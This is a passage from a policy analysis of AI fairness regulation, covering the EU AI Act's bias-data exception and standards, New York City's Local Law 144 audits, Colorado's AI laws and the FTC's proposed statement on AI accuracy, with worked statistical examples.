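|---|---|---|---|
| Provision | Article 10(5) | Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
| Who may use sensitive data | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers and deployers of any AI system |
| Conditions | Strict necessity and general safeguards | Strict necessity and six conditions | Strict necessity and the same six conditions |
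| When it applies | Never took effect | Due on 2 August 2026, but deleted first | Since 27 July 2026 |

The exception in Article 10(5), as enacted in 2024, never applied to anyone. It was one of the high-risk rules, and the omnibus that deleted it took effect six days before those rules were due to apply, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The exception's replacement, Article 4a, is in the Act's first chapter, which already applied, so the delay of the high-risk duties to December 2027 does not affect it. The EU explains in a recital that it wanted providers to be able to look for bias while they prepare for those duties.

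So deployers may rely on the exception now. Whether a credit model already counts as high-risk before December 2027 doesn't matter, because Article 4a covers deployers of both high-risk and other systems. But the exemption for older high-risk systems, read literally, would remove their operators' permission to use the exception as well as their duties. A court would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the purpose stated in the recital, though a cautious bank may want advice from its data-protection authority.

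The bank in the loan case can therefore ask its borrowers about their ethnic origin, on a form separate from the application, and compare predicted with actual repayment in each group. It must first be able to show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, and it must still comply with the rest of the GDPR. As in the United States, the borrowers who answer may not represent the whole group.

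The harder obstacle is the ban on passing the data on. The bank can find the bias but usually cannot change the model, and it is not allowed to send the software company a file that shows each borrower's ethnic origin. It can send totals, for example that the model predicted that 70% of one group would repay and 82% did. Totals may be enough to prove the fault but not to retrain the model.

*Co-designing for Compliance* explores multi-party computation as a technical way round this in hiring. Several organisations calculate a joint result, such as a selection-rate ratio, from encrypted pieces of data without seeing each other's records. This would let a software company monitor its product across many employers. No court has decided whether exchanging encrypted pieces counts as transmitting the data under Article 4a.

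## Whether a firm must prove a result or only follow good practice

A bank that has chosen a measure of bias, and knows which group each applicant belongs to, can measure how biased its model is. The law could require an acceptable result, or it could require only good practice, meaning sensible steps such as testing the model, keeping records and reviewing problems. Under the weaker rule, a bank may comply while using a badly biased model, as long as it tested the model and recorded the results.

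### What measurable assurance needs

Measurable assurance is evidence that a stated fairness measure meets a stated limit, on stated data and with stated confidence. It needs five things:

- a measure, such as the selection-rate ratio;
- a limit, such as 0.80;
- a population, meaning the people the claim is about;
- a confidence level, because a test on a sample can mislead;
- someone who checks the claim, preferably someone who does not profit if it passes.

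A bank might claim, with 95% confidence, that among adults who applied for its consumer loans in Germany in 2027, every ethnic group's approval rate was at least 80% of the highest group's. An auditor with the bank's records could find that claim false. If the bank claims only that it regularly tests its models for bias, the auditor would have to show that the tests never took place to refute it.

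Leaving out any one of the five lets the bank mislead. For example, if the bank does not have to name the population, it can report figures from the one region where its model works well.

### How researchers write a fairness guarantee

Philip Thomas and colleagues set out a general form for such guarantees in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published in *Science* in 2019. The developer chooses a measure of unfairness, a limit, and a small number δ (delta). The training method must then satisfy

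Pr(unfairness of the model > limit) ≤ δ

If δ is 0.05, the chance that the method produces a model over the limit is at most 5%.

The method splits the training records into two parts. It uses the first part to search for an accurate model that it predicts will pass a fairness test. It then runs that test on the second part, which it did not use in the search, and calculates how unfair the model could plausibly be. If the worst plausible figure is within the limit, the developer gets the model. Otherwise the method reports that it found no solution, whereas ordinary training always produces a model, however unfair.

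Thomas and colleagues tested a new method on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting university grades from entrance-exam scores. Ordinary methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The new method kept the gap between the average errors for men and women within a chosen limit, but its predictions were somewhat less accurate.

The guarantee holds only if future applicants resemble the people in the records. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022), by Stephen Giguere and colleagues, extends it to cases where the mix of groups changes after training, if the developer can say how far the mix might change. A lender expanding into a new region could use such a method, but it would not protect the lender against a change the developer had not allowed for, such as a recession that alters who repays. The guarantee also covers only the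 chosen measure of fairness.

### How many applicants a test needs

Take the loan model that approved 56% of group A and 44% of group B, a selection-rate ratio of 0.79. Those rates come from a sample of applicants, and another sample would have given slightly different ones. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval works with the logarithm of the ratio:

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √[(1 − *a*)/(*a* × *n*) + (1 − *b*)/(*b* × *m*)]

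Here *a* and *b* are the two approval rates, and *n* and *m* are the numbers of applicants in groups A and B. With 100 people in each group, the square root comes to 0.143, and converting back from logarithms gives an interval from 0.59 to 1.04. Larger samples narrow it slowly:

| Applicants in each group | 95% interval for a ratio of 0.79 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 to 1.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
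| 10,000 | 0.76 to 0.81 |
| 24,400 | 0.77 to just under 0.80 |

With 100 applicants per group, the result is compatible with anything from a serious disadvantage for group B to a slight advantage. Because 0.79 is so close to the limit of 0.80, it takes about 24,400 applicants per group to show that the ratio is below the limit. Ratios further from 0.80 require much less data. If the model approved 50% of one group and 45% of the other, a ratio of 0.90, about 620 applicants per group would be enough to put the whole confidence interval above 0.80.

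The precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. With 10,000 applicants from group A and only 100 from group B, the interval still runs from 0.63 to 0.98. A firm will therefore find it hardest to give assurance about small minorities, for whom its model may also be least accurate. Jourdan (2024) describes a related problem in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*. Standard fairness measures gave inconsistent results for classifiers that infer people's occupations from their LinkedIn biographies, particularly on smaller data sets.

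A rule with a numerical limit must also specify who loses when the data are inconclusive. With 1,000 applicants per group, neither the bank nor a refused applicant can show whether the bank's ratio is at least 0.80. The bank therefore fails if it has to prove that it meets the limit, but passes if the applicant or a regulator has to prove a breach.

### What the FTC post asked for

Jillson's 2021 advice on testing and independent audits described good practice without naming a measure, a limit or a confidence level. An employer that compared the selection rates of 100 men and 100 women once a year could fairly say it had followed her advice on testing, although such a small test would detect only large disparities.

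American law is stricter once a firm has promised a result, because the firm then needs evidence for its claim, as in the IntelliVision case. If a provider advertises a selection-rate ratio of at least 0.80, it has set its own target and the FTC can hold it to that, but otherwise it has no such target to meet. Even the Rite Aid settlement, which required the company to test for unequal error rates, did not specify how large a difference was acceptable.

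### The testing clause in the EU proposal

The European Commission's proposal came closer to requiring measurable results. Article 9 required providers to test a high-risk system before selling it, against "preliminarily defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The final Act replaces "preliminarily" with "prior" but otherwise keeps the phrase.

Article 9 required a provider to define its metrics in advance, which makes cheating harder. The loan model has equal error rates but unequal approval rates, so a provider that chose its measure after seeing the results could report only the error rates.

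But neither text defines a "probabilistic threshold". It could mean a limit on how often the system errs, such as wrongly refusing no more than 10% of good borrowers. It could also mean a limit that the system must meet with a stated probability, as in the formula from Thomas and colleagues. Only the second meaning would require the provider to account for the uncertainty in a small sample. The clause also does not mention fairness, so a provider could argue that overall accuracy metrics are enough.

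Article 15 required an appropriate level of accuracy, again without setting a number, and made the provider declare the level and the metrics in the instructions. Customers and authorities can check a declared figure. If the provider declares 92% accuracy and a bank measures 80% on similar applicants, the bank has good grounds for a complaint. Providers also had to put the instructions in a public EU database, except for systems used in law enforcement or migration, and the 2024 Act kept this rule. Outsiders could read the declared accuracy of a credit model, but not the test results behind it.

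Annex IV, which lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, linked measurement to discrimination most clearly. The provider had to record the metrics it used to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts", the data it tested on, and how accurate the system was for the specific groups on whom customers would use it. The people responsible had to date and sign the test reports. The final Act also required a description of why the performance metrics suit the system. A provider that never compared groups would struggle to complete these parts of the documentation honestly.

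The Act requires a provider to test against a numerical target, but this requirement is weak because the provider largely chooses both the measure and the limit. A provider could decide in advance that a selection-rate ratio of 0.50 is acceptable, measure 0.60, and record a pass. An authority could object that 0.50 was not appropriate for a credit model, but it would have no figure in the law to cite.

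### Who assesses conformity

A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the EU requirements before the provider sells it or puts it into service. For most uses on the Act's list, including credit and hiring, the provider does this check itself. It confirms that its quality-management system complies, checks its technical documentation against the requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. It must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the system.

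The main exception to self-assessment in the 2021 proposal was remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Providers of these systems needed an independent assessor, known as a notified body, unless they had fully applied harmonised standards. The final Act keeps this approach for biometric systems. The proposal would also have given banks' own credit models an outside check by making the assessment part of the banking supervisor's regular review. The final Act dropped this rule, so a bank that builds its own credit model now does its own assessment.

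The Commission explained in a recital that it wanted to limit outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had more experience with product safety than with the risks of AI. It kept the power to extend it to the other listed uses later. The explanation was reasonable in 2021, when few people had audited a hiring model, but a company that has spent heavily on a product has an obvious reason to interpret its own test results favorably.

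National authorities can inspect the documentation after the system is on sale, and can test the system if the documentation is not enough. An inspection may be thorough, but a provider cannot know whether one will happen.

### Harmonised standards and the draft on bias

A numerical limit could still enter European practice through harmonised standards, which the Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write. Providers don't have to follow these standards. But if a provider follows one that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. Before citing a standard, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

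Most providers will probably prefer this presumption to defending their own method. A standard that specified a fairness measure and a limit could become the normal requirement across Europe, even though no legislature had voted on either.

The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then an extended one of August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties to December 2027.

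By October 2026 only one standard, EN 18286 on quality-management systems, had completed the process. It failed its first vote among the national members, which closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). It was adopted on 12 July and entered into force through the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). EN 18286 covers how a provider organises, maintains and improves its work. The first presumption of compliance under the Act thus depends on good practice within a company, not on a measured result for applicants.

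The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. In February 2026, ETUC reported that the drafters aimed to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before a public enquiry in which national members comment and vote. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed it as under development. The German standards institute DIN now sells a draft edition dated November 2026, which suggests the enquiry has begun or is close. EN 18286 took about a year to go from its enquiry to publication in the Official Journal. At the same pace, the bias standard would be published there only weeks before the high-risk duties apply.

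To save time, CEN and CENELEC have decided that a draft that passes its enquiry can skip the final formal vote, an exceptional and temporary step described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry are then held for the next version. If the bias draft passes, an equality group that objects to one of its measures may see no change in the first edition.

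According to DIN, the draft defines "concepts, measures and requirements" for assessing and treating bias in the data and the model's design. The published scope does not mention a numerical limit, and a single limit is unlikely to suit every kind of high-risk system.

The draft standard is also limited to bias that the provider and deployer do not want, judged by what they specified for the system. A provider might specify only that a credit model should be accurate overall, and then argue that a higher rate of wrongful refusals in one group is outside the standard. Under discrimination law, a practice can be unlawful regardless of what the firm wanted, so a provider that follows the standard may still lose a discrimination case.

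Providers that want guidance sooner can use a technical specification on unwanted bias in classifiers, which the European committee adopted from an international text in 2024. But *Standardised bias?* points out that the specification is not a standard and that following it gives no presumption of compliance.

The drafting of these standards is also confidential, and a civil-society organisation complained that the standards bodies do not have to publish information about the individuals involved. In September 2025 the EU Ombudswoman opened an inquiry into how the Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the process (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*, 2025). If a standard fixes how much worse a model may treat one ethnic group, the public has a stronger claim to know who decided it than it would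 for a standard on the shape of a plug.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City took a different approach with Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish a result but sets no minimum standard for it. The city enacted the law in December 2021, and its rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

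In New York City, an employer may not use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio, which the city calls an impact ratio, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women.

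*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.80. Under Local Law 144, the auditor must report that ratio but not a confidence interval, which with so few applicants would run from 0.59 to 1.09. The auditor may also leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. An employer that published a ratio of 0.30 would have complied with the law, though it might expect a lawsuit under Title VII.

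For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither this test nor the comparison of average scores in an earlier draft of the rules can reliably detect bias. Suppose 50 men score 90, 50 men score 10, 50 women score 55 and 50 women score 45. Half of each sex is above the median and both averages are 50, so neither test shows any bias. Yet an employer that interviews the top 50 candidates will interview only men. The arithmetic holds even though Filippi and colleagues work for an audit company, which has an interest in more elaborate audits.

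The rules also leave auditors much freedom. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules do not specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process, what evidence the auditor should collect, or how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, built software to automate these audits and list data reliability among the problems they met.

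### How employers responded

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 students, acting as job seekers, search the websites of 391 employers for the published audits (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The small number of published audits does not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says it gives the score the same weight as an interview therefore needs no audit, even if another employer using the same software does. An employer without a published audit may have no such tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be withholding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call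 this uncertainty "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell compliance from evasion.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their ratios. A published ratio of 0.60 would help the plaintiffs in a discrimination lawsuit, which can cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation.

The published results looked good, as one would expect given this incentive. Gerchick and colleagues report that the study's 13 distinct reports contained 386 impact ratios, 96% of which were above 0.8. Employers with worse results may not have published them, so we can infer little from this figure about hiring tools in general.

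Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months collecting every audit they could find, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. These included audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors had posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results.

Many reports also lacked demographic data for some applicants, which could change the result. Suppose an audit shows that a tool advanced 500 of 1,000 men and 425 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.85. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool advanced 40 of them. If all 200 were women, the true rate for women is 465 of 1,200, and the ratio falls to 0.78. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a breach of the four-fifths rule. This worst case does not show that the tools were biased, but a published ratio is weak evidence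 of fairness if the missing data could change whether the tool passes.

### The state comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the Comptroller's audit, which covered July 2023 to June 2025. The city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The agency had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

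The city relied on complaints to find violations, so the auditors also placed test calls to its 311 hotline. Three-quarters of the calls about hiring tools never reached the right agency. DCWP agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

The comptroller examined whether the city enforced the audit and publication rules, and Wright and colleagues examined whether employers published anything. Nobody has shown whether Local Law 144 made hiring fairer, and Wright and colleagues argue that the law's design makes this impossible to know.

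Measured against the five needs, the city's law is the only one of the four texts below that fixes a measure, and none of them fixes a limit:

| | FTC post, 2021 | EU proposal, 2021 | AI Act, current text | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | None | Provider chooses in advance | Provider chooses in advance and explains why it is appropriate | Impact ratio |
| Limit | None | Provider chooses | Provider chooses | None |
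| Population | Protected classes | People on whom customers will use the system | People on whom customers will use the system | Applicants by sex, race or ethnicity |
| Confidence level | None | "Probabilistic thresholds", undefined | "Probabilistic thresholds", undefined | None |
| Who checks | Independent auditor, as a suggestion | Usually the provider | Usually the provider | Independent auditor |

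### The case for fixed limits

With a fixed limit, firms know in advance what they have to achieve and can't choose a measure that makes their product look good. The limit is also easier to enforce, because an inspector can compare two numbers instead of judging whether a provider examined its data carefully enough. New York's officials missed most of the problems that the state's auditors noticed in the same 32 audits, and national authorities will have to make much harder judgements under the EU's requirements on bias.

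The best reply is that a fixed limit on the wrong measure can rule out a good model. In the loan example, 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay. A model that made no mistakes would approve only those people, so its selection-rate ratio would be 40/60 = 0.67, below a required minimum of 0.80. To pass, the bank would have to lend to people who would default or refuse people who would repay.

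A limit on error rates would avoid this problem but create others. The bank does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid, and an employer with 100 applicants a year has too few to show compliance with much confidence under any measure. Firms may also do no more than meet the limit. Wright and colleagues observe that American employers and developers already have strong incentives to target the four-fifths threshold. An employer whose tool scores 0.81 may see no reason to look for a fairer one.

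### The case for judgement in context

Zehlike and colleagues argue that where rights or interests conflict, courts usually try to satisfy each of them in part. A judge can ask why the gap exists, how much harm a wrongful refusal does, and whether a less harmful model was available. Answering all of these questions takes more than a single ratio. Auditors have come to a similar view. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats a purely mathematical view of bias as insufficient and adds criteria on governance and risk assessment to the impact ratios that New York requires.

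But a flexible standard tends to favour whoever applies it first, which here is the firm. Judging a system in context takes a competent person with the relevant data, and under the AI Act that person will usually work for the provider. A judge can consider the matter only if someone sues, and a refused applicant rarely has the figures she would need to start a case. New York's law also left employers to judge whether it covered their tools, and few of them published anything.

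This reply is more damaging, because judgement by the interested party can't be corrected the way a badly chosen limit can, by adjusting it for each use. It would probably be better to set the measures for each use, require firms to publish them with confidence intervals, and treat a missed limit as a reason to ask questions. US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule in roughly this way. A bank with a ratio of 0.79 would have to explain the gap and show what alternatives it had tested. The flawless model could pass such an inquiry, and a bank with a ratio of 0.81 could still face a discrimination claim.

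Small employers could meet such a rule by pooling their results. An auditor needs only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group to calculate a ratio and its confidence interval, so employers could send totals to the provider without revealing any individual's ethnic origin. Fifty employers with 100 applicants from each group would together have 5,000 per group. The pooled figure could still hide one employer whose settings exclude most applicants from a minority, and that employer's own numbers might be too small to prove it.

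## Whether correcting a model for bias deceives the people who use it

A firm that finds bias in its model can collect better data, drop a variable or adjust the results for one group. In 2021 the FTC's staff warned firms that failed to prevent biased results. In July 2026 the agency's commissioners proposed a warning about the corrections, saying that a company may be deceiving its users if it steers an AI system away from accuracy without telling them.

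### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to replace a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" with one light national policy on AI. It criticised Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination and gave the FTC 90 days to issue a policy statement explaining when the FTC Act's ban on deception preempts, or overrides, state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The order assumed that some state laws do require this. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), writing with eight other groups, objects that the statement came from this instruction, not from any FTC study or investigation.

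The FTC missed the deadline in March. On 1 July the FTC (2026) announced that both of its commissioners had voted to seek comments on a draft. On 7 July the Federal Register published the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) at 91 Fed. Reg. 41638. The public had until 31 July to comment.

### The argument from deception

The commissioners' argument has five steps:

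1. Companies sell AI systems as accurate. According to the notice, they have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give "the best output possible" within the limits of technology and resources.
2. Users believe this. They have no reason to expect "outputs that are distorted by undisclosed ideological objectives".
3. Companies that "steer the outputs of their AI systems toward unexpected objectives" are therefore likely to deceive their users. The commissioners imagine a developer that secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions.
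4. The company's motive makes no difference. Steering can deceive even when a company does it "in an effort to comply with state laws", in the words of an FTC summary that Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reprints.
5. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers "obviously conflicts with Section 5's express purpose". Federal law therefore preempts it by implication, but only "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

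The theory covers only deliberate design choices. A company does not break the law if its chatbot invents a fact because of technical limits, though it might if it lies about how often this happens. A company can pursue an aim other than accuracy if it tells users clearly. The disclosure cannot be "hidden away", and according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, general disclaimers are unlikely to be enough.

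If the first two steps are true, the third is ordinary deception law. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, accepts that the FTC can sue a company that promises a chatbot without a political agenda and secretly gives it one. But few companies have promised that. The marketing the commissioners cite includes OpenAI's remark that it is working to make its systems "more useful and reliable" and xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026), in a public comment for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, contrast these slogans with the measurable claims in the cases the FTC relies on, such as a promise of no hidden fees. They ask whether the FTC could also have sued Fox News over its motto "Fair & Balanced".

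The deception argument therefore depends mostly on the implied promise, and the FTC has rejected a similar theory before. In *International Harvester* (1984), its staff argued that selling a tractor implied that the tractor was reasonably safe, so the maker's silence about a fuel hazard was deceptive. The commissioners refused to treat pure silence as deception because the concept would expand "virtually without limits". They treated the silence as unfair instead. Moriarty, who once advised former FTC chair Lina Khan, points out that today's commissioners do not use an unfairness theory here.

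The evidence that users trust AI outputs is also thin. The commissioners cite a finding that people accept these outputs without further checks more than 90% of the time. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the figure comes from a Forbes column about research by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. But people may skip a check because the question is trivial. The Lawyers' Committee also cites several surveys in which Americans say they distrust AI.

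### Chatbots and decisions about people

Most of the notice concerns chatbots. It quotes marketing by chatbot makers and gives questions about health, money and relationships as examples of trust. The commissioners accept that a chatbot's users may want it to "balance succinctness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and other objectives", or may ask for something untrue, such as a story.

The notice contains much less about decisions on credit or jobs. According to Steptoe's summary, it starts from the premise that consumers use AI to obtain accurate "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which is broad enough to include a credit score. Otherwise, the commissioners discuss such decisions mainly when they criticise Colorado. They warn in a footnote that a ban on algorithmic discrimination may "force AI models to produce false results".

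The argument fits these decisions poorly. Someone who asks a chatbot a question also relies on the answer, but in the loan case the software company describes the model to the bank, the bank relies on it, and the applicant receives the decision. If the software company secretly made the model less accurate, it could deceive the bank, which paid for good predictions of repayment. But a bank that corrects its own model knows about the change. The applicant did not choose the model, and usually nobody has told her that it is accurate. The commissioners do not explain whom a bank would deceive by correcting its own model.

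They could answer that she is a consumer too. The ACLU (2026) notes that the FTC has long read "consumer" broadly enough to cover a worker whom an AI tool evaluates. But EPIC argues in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that such a person expects lawful treatment, including freedom from discrimination. EPIC cites a July 2026 poll in which 75% of people wanted companies to prove that AI systems used for jobs, loans and housing do not discriminate. The poll came from a civil-rights coalition and measured what people want, which may differ from what they assume. Still, the commissioners offer no evidence that a loan applicant expects a lender to put accuracy ahead of the law.

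The ACLU makes the same distinction between chatbots and decisions on constitutional grounds. In its view, a developer's choices about what a chatbot may write resemble a newspaper's editorial choices, which the First Amendment protects from government interference. Refusing someone a job is conduct, and a law against discriminatory refusals does not force anyone to say something false. The FTC already regulates the accuracy of such decisions. In July 2026 it announced a Fair Credit Reporting Act settlement with RentGrow over inaccurate tenant-screening reports.

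### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's law was the order's main example and is a good test of the argument. The legislature passed the original, SB 24-205, in 2024. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan, housing or health care. Deployers and developers (Colorado's term for providers) had to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law defined such discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so it did not ban every difference between groups.

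Industry objected, and the legislature postponed the law's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general in federal court. According to Inserra and colleagues, xAI argued that it trains its model to seek "objective truth" and to state facts without regard to their political effect. That argument concerns a chatbot, and Colorado's law would have applied to a chatbot only when somebody used it for a consequential decision, such as ranking job applicants. The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April and argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling developers to discriminate. Three days later the court halted enforcement, without deciding who was right, because the law was likely to be replaced.

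The replacement, SB 26-189, passed in May. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) compares the two laws:

| | SB 24-205 (2024, repealed) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care to prevent it | Existing state discrimination law applies |
| Deployer's preparation | Risk-management policy, impact assessment and reviews | None of these |
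| Before a decision | Notice, including any right to opt out of profiling | Notice |
| After an adverse decision | Explanation, correction of data, appeal | Access to data, correction, human review |
| What the provider tells the deployer | Uses, data, limits, known risks of discrimination | Uses, data, limits, later changes |

The new law covers any technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision in one of seven fields, including lending and employment. If a model contributes to unlawful discrimination, the law divides liability between the provider and the deployer according to their responsibility. A provider is not liable if the deployer used the model in a way the provider did not intend. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 for each violation. A firm normally has 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

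Under SB 24-205, the bank in the loan case would have had to assess the model's risk of discrimination. SB 26-189 instead requires the bank to tell the applicant that it uses the model and, if it refuses her, to let her correct her data and request that a person reconsider. The new law therefore protects her less against a model that underrates her whole group, because her own data may be correct.

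### The FTC's objection to both laws

The commissioners criticise the 2024 law for making companies "avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts", even when the impact would come from a customer's foreseeable use of the output. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, replies that this "broad duty" applied only to consequential decisions, which do not include a chatbot's answer to a history question.

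In a footnote, the commissioners acknowledge that Colorado has changed its law but say the new version "poses many of the same concerns". They object to its liability rules, under which they think a company will predictably "suppress accuracy and interpose other objectives, such as so-called 'equity'" to avoid being sued, and then hide what it has done.

This is a forecast, and the Lawyers' Committee points out that the notice cites no documented case of a company deceiving a user in this way. SB 26-189 also makes such concealment harder because it requires providers to notify deployers of updates and modifications. A provider that quietly changed its credit model to protect itself would probably break Colorado's law as well as the FTC Act.

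The objection also extends well beyond Colorado. SB 26-189 mostly applies existing discrimination law to automated decisions, so the pressure the commissioners object to comes from discrimination law itself. Title VII puts the same pressure on anyone who makes or uses hiring software, as Workday has found. Title VII is a federal statute, so the FTC cannot claim to preempt it. If a law against disparate impact forced companies to deceive their customers, Congress would have been requiring them to do so since 1991.

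### When a correction raises accuracy

The commissioners treat fairness and accuracy as conflicting goals. The National Consumer Law Center disagrees. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, its director of racial justice advocacy, Odette Williamson, argues that removing bias makes AI systems "more accurate, not less". Correcting for bias can lower or raise accuracy, depending on the correction.

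Take the earlier model that misjudges 5% of group A, which makes up 95% of the people, and 30% of group B, for an overall error rate of 6.25%. The provider collects more records on B, and the error rate for that group falls to 10%. The overall rate is now

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 10% = 5.25%

The model is fairer and more accurate, and nobody in group A is worse off. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) gives face recognition as a real example. Early systems learned mostly from pictures of white men and did badly on everyone else, until developers used better training data. A company that corrects a model this way gives its customers what it promised and has no hidden aim to disclose.

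### When a correction lowers accuracy

The earlier loan model judged 80% of applicants correctly in each group of 1,000, but approved 56% of group A and 44% of group B. The provider could equalise the approval rates by giving group B a looser cut-off.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: correct decisions | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Group B: correct decisions | 800 of 1,000 | 760 of 1,000 |
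| Overall accuracy | 80% | 78% |
| Group B: good borrowers approved | 320 | 360 |
| Group B: loans that go bad | 120 | 200 |

The bank gains 40 good borrowers and 80 bad ones. If the provider sold this model as the most accurate it could build and did not disclose the second cut-off, the bank would have a fair complaint, and the commissioners' theory fits this case well.

But discrimination law rarely requires this correction, because a lender can keep an accurate model unless a less harmful one would serve it equally well. A separate cut-off for an ethnic group would also probably be disparate treatment. Colorado's 2024 law covered only unlawful differences, so it did not clearly require the correction either. Small trade-offs are harder cases. A provider might drop postcodes from a model to reduce its effect on a minority, and the error rate might rise from 10% to 10.5%. A court could require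 the provider to do this, and a provider that has advertised an error rate of 10% should then change the advertisement.

### What "accurate" means

Both calculations assume that somebody knows the right answers. In hiring, the records often show only whom recruiters chose. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each could do the job well. Past recruiters picked all 50 capable men but only 30 of the capable women. One model reproduces the recruiters' choices exactly, while a corrected model selects all 100 capable applicants.

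| | Agrees with the recruiters | Right about who can do the job |
|---|---|---|
| Model that copies the records | 200 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Corrected model | 180 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The correction cuts accuracy from 100% to 90% when accuracy is measured against the records, but raises it from 90% to 100% when it is measured against ability. Zweifel-Keegan raises this problem with the notice, where "accuracy" could mean that a model reflects its training data, however skewed, or that it reflects the world. The ACLU cites a LinkedIn algorithm that recommended men over women because the men searched for jobs more aggressively, though they were no better qualified. Correcting it might have made it worse at predicting clicks but better at finding good candidates.

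ZwillGen objects more generally that the commissioners write as if a model had a natural, truthful state that developers then distort. A language model starts out predicting likely words, and developers must train it further to make it reliable, so they steer it at every stage. ZwillGen asked three chatbots for the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century and got three different answers, none of them wrong. For questions like that, an enforcer has no "best" output to compare with the one the user received.

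This objection is weaker for credit models than for chatbots. A borrower repays or defaults, so a bank can check its predictions, at least for the people it lent to. That makes it easier to hold a company to its claims about a credit model's accuracy, but the FTC can already do that without the new theory. ZwillGen recommends this existing approach of asking what the company claimed and whether it has the evidence.

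### Critics who also dislike the Colorado law

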